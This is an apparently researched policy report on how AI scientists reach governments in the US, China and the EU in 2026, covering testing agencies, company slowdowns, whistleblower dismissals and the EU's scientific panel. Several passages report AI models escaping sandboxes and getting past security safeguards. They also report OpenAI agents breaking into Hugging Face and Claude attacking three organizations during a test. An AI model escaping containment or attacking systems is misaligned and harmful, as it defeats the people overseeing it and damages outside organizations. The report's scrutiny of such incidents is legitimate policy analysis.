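AI researchers have never agreed about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejected the extinction warnings of 2023 as absurd. He argued that current systems were far from human intelligence and that engineers could design future ones to be safe. Capabilities have since grown much faster than he expected, which weakens his first argument more than his second. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that the pause letter distracted attention from harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power.

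More recent critics accept that AI is powerful. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will be transformative and keep improving quickly. They expect its effects to depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this must lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand harm, rather than organize policy around superintelligence.

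Other researchers think the companies' warnings are too mild. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver should stop instead of slowing down. Experts inside the companies also disagree about the goal. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

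These disagreements let an administration choose the experts it prefers, as similar disagreements did in the debate over gain-of-function research. But the critics differ mostly about how bad the outcome could be and how soon it could happen. Many of them could support better testing and public reporting, which would provide more evidence on both questions.

### Who controls the test results

The name and purpose of the federal government's body for testing AI models have changed with each shift in policy. Biden's Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on evaluating foreign models. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

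CAISSI is a very small organization. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute has run it since. By August CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and members of Congress had begun to ask why.

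The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but according to CBS News, it had still not released the framework by 10 September. Outside researchers therefore could not tell which tests the government wanted or which results would worry it.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who decide AI policy. The same month Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI czar. By November, former officials were saying that the White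 House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally.

Supporters think the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There is some precedent for this, as Truman's science advisers had little influence until Eisenhower moved them into the White House after Sputnik. Officials who test models could now warn the people around the president directly. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The staff would also depend more on a few senior officials, and Nixon showed that a president can easily get rid of inconvenient advisers.

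The halt in publication came before the move, so the move did not cause it. But the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run CAISI about six months before October, so the White House may have been involved in the decision to stop publishing. Advising the president does not require the centre to withhold its results. Experts would be in the strongest position if they could both advise the White House and publish their tests, because Congress and the press could then judge whether officials had ignored the evidence.

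Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which gives researchers a formal route to the president. But Sacks, who chairs the council, opposes mandatory approval and has already rejected the companies' main requests.

### Employers as a second gate

Most evidence about frontier models is produced inside the companies that build them, so researchers there need their employers' cooperation to warn the government in detail. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

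According to the Associated Press, the three researchers gave a different account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

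Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and AI companies have good reasons to guard information that would help someone steal or misuse a model. Outsiders cannot judge between the accounts without seeing what the researchers disclosed. Either way, colleagues may become more cautious, as Oppenheimer's fellow advisers had reason to after his hearing.

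The dismissals also show that the July signatories' freedom to speak proves little. OpenAI had endorsed their statement, which contained opinions but no secrets. Pachocki and Hubinger could likewise say publicly that they were worried. But a legislator deciding whether to limit a particular model needs to know how it behaved in tests, and companies protect that kind of information most closely.

California's law bars large developers from punishing certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It less clearly protects someone who takes a concern to a private evaluator. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem, because a company that had agreed to give them the same access as an employee would find it harder to object when its staff spoke to them. But the company could refuse or end the arrangement unless a law required it.

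### When companies restrain themselves

OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Lotz describes a September delay in training OpenAI's most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

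Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, though no particular incident had prompted it. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) also outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejected a pause as neither possible nor desirable.

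Anthropic will try out a short version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the two weeks inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. On that assumption, and if each wait delays the next model by its full length, the waiting periods would add:

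- 6 × 14 = 84 days under Anthropic's experiment
- 6 × 60 to 6 × 90 = 360 to 540 days under the proposed law

Only the legal version comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger. The gap also shows how far he thinks one company can go before its competitors must do the same. Anthropic's shares were about 8 per cent higher early that day, so investors did not seem to mind the delay.

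Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. Altman called for limits on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence can become, and for raising those limits as safety measures and human abilities improve. He wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

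Such a limit would need an agreed measure of intelligence and a way to predict a model's score before training finished. Altman had discussed three of the industry's pacing proposals with his staff in October, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree. A waiting period is cruder but easier to check, because an evaluator inside the company could see whether staff had used the new model too soon.

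These delays are real, but the government did not order them and the companies can end them whenever they like, so they are not state restraint. They do not bind competitors, and the United States has not given up anything it wanted to do. They resemble the biologists' pause of 1974, which the National Institutes of Health turned into lasting rules through its grants. Investors and customers, not the government, pay for most frontier AI, so the government would need legislation or strict conditions in its contracts to turn these delays into lasting rules.

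### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has tried to use its contracts to make an AI developer lift restrictions on how its models are used. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which can also keep military contractors from using its products. At almost the same time, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar safeguards.

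Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures because she thought they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Those preliminary rulings left open how far the government can punish a supplier for refusing to allow military uses of its technology.

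Anthropic stayed in contact with the administration despite the dispute. The company took part in the September meeting at the White House. By early December the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) describes the request, which the *New York Times* first reported.

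Anthropic restricted how the state could use Anthropic's models, but there is little sign that it restrained the state more broadly, since the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. If OpenAI's safeguards were as similar to Anthropic's as OpenAI said, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's insistence on enforcing them. Anthropic could also take its dispute to court, an option that scientists in the Manhattan Project lacked. It could do so because it was a wealthy private company with a contract to defend and because much of the dispute was public.

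### What a national AI project would change

Some Americans want the government to build the most advanced AI itself. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that national security would force the government to take charge of the work within a few years. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match or surpass people at every mental task. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), warning that China would notice it and might sabotage it or speed up its own.

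The table compares the present arrangement with a classified project in which the government controlled the work.

| | Private companies, as now | Classified national project |
|---|---|---|
| Who can slow development | Each company, for its own models | The president |
| Who sees the test results | The company, evaluators it admits and some officials | People with security clearance |
| Where a dissenting researcher can go | Rival companies, the press, legislatures and courts | Superiors, inspectors general and a few members of Congress |
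| Risk of speaking publicly | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Loss of clearance or prosecution |

A national project would have advantages for experts who wanted restraint. It could end the race between American companies and remove the antitrust problem. It would probably protect model weights better, and its senior scientists would have regular access to the government. A president who accepted their advice could slow the work by order, as Gorbachev halted nuclear tests. But the present administration regards slowing down as a danger in itself, so it would be more likely to use that authority to go faster.

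If the work were classified, experts would lose other places to take their concerns, and that loss would be harder to reverse. Pachocki, Coxon and Hubinger could not have published their warnings so freely if the facts behind them had been classified. Congress would probably hear the details through a small committee, and in 1949 members of such a committee pushed for the hydrogen bomb. Outside scientists would know too little to correct official claims, and staff who had doubts could not take them to a rival company or an independent evaluator.

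The cryptography request shows how this could begin without a formal project. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The National Security Agency also asked the two companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Secrecy is easy to justify here because publication could help attackers before anyone repairs the systems.

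The administration asked for this narrow pause as soon as it saw a direct threat to national security, even though China might be working on the same problem. That also makes its claim that it cannot ask companies to pause harder to defend. But officials chose this limit for their own reasons, and the public cannot tell what part the companies' researchers played in the decision.

Secrecy would do less damage if the government classified only the most dangerous details and published safety results and reports of serious incidents. Critics of the Safeguard missile defence persuaded half the Senate with only that kind of partial knowledge.

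## AI researchers and the Chinese party-state, 2023 to 2026

American officials who refuse to slow frontier AI usually give China as the reason. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, summarizes their argument: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. He reports that many of the people who made this argument to him admitted they were not experts on China.

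Chinese AI scientists have regular ways of reaching the country's leaders, and the scientists' worries about losing control of AI appear in official documents. But as of early December 2026, no Chinese rule limited how capable a model could become. The government had rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown, and there was no public sign that a new US-China dialogue on AI had met.

### How scientists reach the leadership

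Researchers' most direct channel to the party's leaders is the study session of the Politburo, a group of about two dozen top officials. An expert lectures, and Xi Jinping then tells the officials what he wants. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, lectured on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. Zhu, in *AI Empowerment of National Security*, quotes Xi telling the 2025 session to face China's gaps squarely and to promote AI innovation, industry, applications and oversight. The party does not publish the lectures, so outsiders cannot tell what the scientists argued. It also chooses the subject and the speaker, so an invitation is weak evidence that a scientist put anything on the agenda.

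Scientists also sit on advisory committees. Gao belongs to a national committee that advises on AI strategy. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has led a committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. Under its 2021 ethical norms, people should be able to stop an AI system at any time, and AI should always remain under human control. Xi used nearly the same phrase in Washington five years later. The experts may have supplied the wording, but a promise of human control does little to constrain a government until somebody defines the term.

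Researchers at state laboratories have disagreed about how to balance AI development and safety. Gao wants development to come first. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should advance as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. Taken literally, it would require developers to slow down whenever safety fell behind. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has said openly that slowing down a little would be better than rushing.

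Standards bodies turn expert opinion into official text. A technical committee on cybersecurity standards, supervised by the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the national AI safety governance framework. Specialists move between this work and the universities. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University wrote a report on the risks of superintelligence for a forum at the World AI Conference in July, and their advisers included Fan Kefeng of the state electronics standards institute. Ideas can enter the standards through this kind of overlap, though the overlap does not prove that any particular idea did.

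Tsinghua's institutes have worked mostly on relations with other countries. Sun Chenghao, of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, wants China and the United States to decide which AI incidents they must report to each other, and to bring technical experts into regular talks between officials. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reported his proposals on the day Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. Sun lists loss of control over AI agents among the risks the two countries share.

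Two other Tsinghua scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The group held its fifth meeting in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants warned that groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year. They asked governments to cooperate against such attacks and biological misuse.

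These meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences, but China lets its scientists attend, whereas the Soviet government kept Sakharov at home. If the leadership refuses their advice, Chinese scientists have no independent legislature, courts or press to take it to, so these meetings are the closest they have to an alternative.

In 2025 several leading experts also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment expected it to shape discussion of frontier risks but saw substantial obstacles within China. The association has no power to approve or block a model.

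### Who has authority over AI

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group, to strengthen the United States' position in technology. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, SCSP (2026) says that Americans mainly ask how fast AI should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure it, while Chinese officials mainly ask how fast it can spread without weakening the party's control over information, data and social order.

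Two powerful bodies work on political control. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service and protects the party from political threats at home. Greitens (2025) found that the ministry had become more visible and apparently more influential under Xi. The Cyberspace Administration, a party organ, enforces content rules, registers algorithms and oversees security assessments.

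Two other agencies, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, push for speed. They carry out the "AI+" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Local officials have their own reasons to build data centres and show off new uses of AI. These divisions are not strict, since the industry ministry helped write the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and every agency answers to the same party leaders.

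Researchers who worry about frontier risks have no comparably strong agency behind them. Their main official partner is the Ministry of Science and Technology, which helped write the ethics review rules. Security officials can point to forged videos already spreading, and industry officials have a target to meet by 2027, but scientists who warn about losing control of AI are describing something that may happen later. The armed forces are unlikely allies. SCSP found little sign in public military doctrine that anyone favours restraint, and China made the adoption of AI in warfare a formal goal in 2019.

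The leadership's growing interest in AI has helped these researchers less than one might expect. According to an interview published by China Media Project, leaders once treated AI mainly as a matter of public opinion, which they could leave to the Cyberspace Administration, but came to see it as a matter of national power. This change gave scientists a hearing on dangers other than forbidden speech, but it also gave the government a stronger reason not to fall behind. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, similarly observed that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to competition and technical progress.

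### Published warnings and binding rules

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The first version of the safety framework followed in September and warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The latest version, from 2026, covers both loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Chinese experts have therefore got their concerns into national documents, but most of the documents that discuss frontier risks do not require developers to do anything.

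| Measure | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety governance framework, 2024, since updated | Loss of control, biological risks and many others | Guidance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, 2025 | Thresholds for stronger safeguards or for stopping | The laboratory's own policy |
| Company safety pledges, since 2024 | Testing and risk management | Voluntary |
| Ethics review rules, 2023 | Research with ethical risks, including some autonomous systems | Binding |
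| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Content, data and security of public services | Binding |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Marks on AI-generated media | Binding |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | A general promise to monitor and supervise AI risks | Law, but sets no threshold |

The Shanghai laboratory's framework comes closest to a limit on capability. Its yellow lines are early warnings that a developer should add safeguards and restrict release. Its red lines mark dangers the laboratory considers intolerable, and a developer whose model crosses one should suspend development or deployment. None of the leading models the laboratory tested in 2025 crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. Those models are now far out of date, and no Chinese regulator is required to act if a newer one crosses either kind of line.

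The government is much more exact about content. A technical standard issued in 2024 calls for companies to test a model with at least 2,000 questions and show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of its answers are acceptable. The underlying rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, so they do not cover models that a company trains and uses only internally, and those models might be the first to speed up AI research.

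The ethics review rules give experts more formal power than the safety framework does. They require outside specialists to conduct an additional review of a short list of projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger health or safety. The list also includes algorithms that can mobilize public opinion, so the rules serve political control as well as physical safety.

Chinese companies do some safety work. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 international safety commitments in Seoul, and others later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. SCSP argues that Chinese developers worry more about breaking political content rules, which could end their business, than about a catastrophe that may never happen.

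China could still adopt binding rules. In May 2026 the government confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. In July the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026) saying that rules had to keep up more promptly as the technology became more powerful. China had earlier turned its guidelines on edited embryos into criminal law, but only after He Jiankui had broken them, and the government gave up nothing it wanted by doing so.

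### The response to the American calls for a slowdown

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, a magazine linked to the Cyberspace Administration published an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. The essay was probably not a reply, since it appeared only a day later. According to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), Chen named six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime.

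Chen began with political security. He feared that hostile forces would use synthetic video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing forgery involving a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not slower development. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, points out that Chen repeated much of Xi's language from the World AI Conference in July, so the essay probably reflected settled policy.

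The Foreign Ministry answered the American companies on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, according to Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Guo called for open and inclusive development. He objected to the motives and terms of the American proposal but left open whether China would accept some other limit.

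Amodei's terms were unattractive to China. He wanted democratic countries to slow only as far as they could without losing their lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to block its access to data centres abroad. China would have had to accept second place while its rival made catching up harder. The Soviet Union, by contrast, agreed to limit missile defence only after it had caught up in long-range missiles. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

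State media went further than the ministry. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused the American executives of trying to keep their hold on the market. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Chinese technology executives mostly kept quiet, whereas the heads of the leading American companies had themselves argued for slowing down.

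### Human control and the US-China dialogue

Xi said during his September visit to Washington that AI must remain under human control. The two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development. The White House said the next meeting of the dialogue would be held by November.

Xi and President Trump met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said people should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting was short and added little. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

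The November deadline passed without a publicly confirmed session of the dialogue, though the two governments may have met privately. A conversation between the presidents does not count as a session. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* cites a South China Morning Post account that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit. On 3 December Kanchwala described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. An earlier US-China dialogue on AI met only once, in Geneva in May 2024.

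The incident channel was also unfinished. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said in December that the two sides still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents to report. Sun had made similar suggestions in September. Chinese scholars may have helped to prepare the agreement, but state media often publish proposals that officials already favour, so the order of events does not show how much the scholars contributed.

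### The Hong Kong forum

On 2 December the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, where senior Chinese advisers discussed the slowdown calls. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had published new essays two days earlier. The South China Morning Post reported the discussion the next day. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Kanchwala and Faisal, 2026) summarizes its main points.

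"Development is paramount," Gao said. He preferred to make systems trustworthy and did not want the government to hold back AI over one concern or another. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. If regulators applied that test strictly, they might have to restrict some of the most advanced work in China. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and the panellists in Hong Kong agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI that helps to build its successors.

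Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Aviation regulation is more demanding than his opposition to a slowdown suggests, and stricter than any country's regulation of frontier AI. A manufacturer must prove that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, and regulators can ground the whole fleet after a crash.

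Xue, who moderated the panel, was more cautious, warning that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. If he is right, Gao's exception would be hard to enforce, because regulators might not learn that a system had exceeded its design until afterward.

### Do these experts mean what they say?

Gao and Gong may simply believe that slowing down would be a mistake. They gave specific reasons, and many American researchers who face no political pressure agree with them. Gong had also been consistent. In January, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), he explained that the "AI+" plan puts spreading the technology ahead of building human-level AI. Both men lead institutions that benefit from state support for AI, as Ovchinnikov's branch of biology benefited from Soviet weapons money, but their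 views could still be sincere.

Chinese experts have previously supported slowing AI development in public, which suggests that the idea is not completely banned, though calling for a slowdown may still be unsafe. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported that experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Zeng went further in a February 2026 interview with a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper. He said that current methods of teaching AI human values would probably fail with superintelligence, and that it was "better to slow down a bit" than risk an irreversible disaster. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published extracts from the interview in English.

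The Chinese text suggests that Zeng's advice was acceptable because he was recommending caution to the whole world, and to rich countries first, rather than criticizing Chinese policy. In the version that People's Daily (2026) printed, the interviewer complained that some developed countries were pushing ahead at full speed. Zeng answered that all governments, especially those of developed countries with advanced technology, had a duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence. The English extracts dropped the word "developed". Zeng also praised China's own proposals for global governance, and he spoke seven months before the Foreign Ministry took its position. A prominent scientist who repeated his advice after September and applied it to Chinese companies would be much better evidence of freedom to disagree, but none of the speakers quoted from Hong Kong did so.

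Some of these experts may also urge caution in private. Gorbachev's advisers did their most effective work out of public view, and Chinese scientists have enough contact with officials to do the same. In mid-November *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The article suggests that the concern has reached people close to the leadership, but it does not show who raised it with them, and it does not call for slowing down. Experts can also argue for speed in private, and outsiders may not learn what advice Xi received until an archive opens.

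The public evidence best supports the view that Gao and Gong believe what they said. Political limits better explain why nobody said that China should slow its own companies whether or not the United States does. Both explanations can be true, because a scientist who agrees with official policy has no reason to test how much disagreement the party would allow. There is too little evidence to say whether anyone is privately pressing for a slowdown.

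### Control, speed and safety

SCSP's contrast between control and speed fits the strongest Chinese institutions well. Chen put political security first and offered no trade-off between it and development, and the "AI+" plan measures success by adoption. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) also concluded that Beijing worries more about people using AI to divide society than about machines going rogue.

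The contrast fits the wider Chinese debate less well. Zeng weighed safety against speed in almost the same terms as an American researcher would, and the party's newspaper published him. *Qiushi* treated the threat to humanity's survival as a danger in its own right. Wen had a third concern, that people would submit to algorithms they could neither understand nor question and become "data nodes". SCSP acknowledges that a frontier-risk community exists but judges it much weaker than the security and industrial agencies, and the binding rules support that judgment. The Chinese word *anquan* makes these positions harder to separate because it means both safety and security. An official who promises *anquan* may be thinking of a runaway model, a cyberattack or a threat to the party.

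The Chinese government's concern with control may give it a reason to restrain AI that could escape that control. If Xi became convinced of the danger, he could order Chinese companies to stop without winning over a legislature. But confidence in that power may also make the warnings seem less urgent. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a possible official response to a rogue system, which is to cut the power, shut down the internet and round up the people responsible. That would work only if the system was still running on machines officials could reach and they noticed the problem in time, and Xue warned in Hong Kong that even the developers might not notice.

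## AI experts in the European Union and in international bodies

The European Union gives AI experts a legal role that their American and Chinese colleagues lack. A panel of 60 independent scientists can formally warn the EU's regulator about a dangerous model, and the regulator must then decide whether to act. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public record of such a warning. Bloomberg had reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission had not opened them by that date. Several international bodies also study the dangers of AI, but none reports to governments that are negotiating a limit on frontier AI.

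### How experts wrote the code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

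The Act left the details to a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, chose 13 independent experts who had volunteered, including Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They received 354 written comments on their first draft and met separately with the companies. The Commission published the final text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), on 10 July 2025.

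The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A company that signs it must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may continue to develop or release a model only if the risk stays within that level. The experts thus put a conditional promise to stop into an official European document. But each company decides how strict its promise is, unless the AI Office objects.

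Signing the code is voluntary, though the law also applies to companies that refuse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta rejected the whole code because it thought the rules restricted innovation. TechInformed found no Chinese company on the list of signatories. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

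The Commission could have issued its own rules if the experts had not finished, so the experts had more influence over what the rules required than over whether the EU had any.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risks. Its members include Bengio and three others who helped lead the code's working groups. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish their interests.

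The panel can warn the AI Office through a "qualified alert", which works as follows:

1. A majority of the members, at least 31 of the 60, must support the alert. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a specific danger across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
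3. The AI Office either closes the alert or takes action. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate the model or ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can ultimately restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The AI Office can refuse, and if it accepts, only the few panel members working on that task may see the documents.

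These rules guarantee the experts access to the regulator but leave the decision to officials. President Truman's advisers on the hydrogen bomb were in much the same position. The panel's members must also keep confidential information secret. The AI Board, which represents the EU's national governments, gives them a second but limited way to be heard. The AI Office must report to the Board on the panel's requests for documents, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the panel's work to the Board in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

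Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until its own enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed no one to the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert since, but it may have issued one without it being published. The regulation requires officials to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts. The panel has influenced enforcement less formally. On 9 October it held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic,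 according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether the incident had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed.

The AI Office was already looking into these incidents, so the panel probably improved the Office's questions but did not cause the inquiry. An alert would matter more if officials were reluctant to act, which has not happened in public yet.

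### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales. The first cases concern incidents from that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations after reaching the internet during a test. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin 2026).

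Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission's position had not changed by 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

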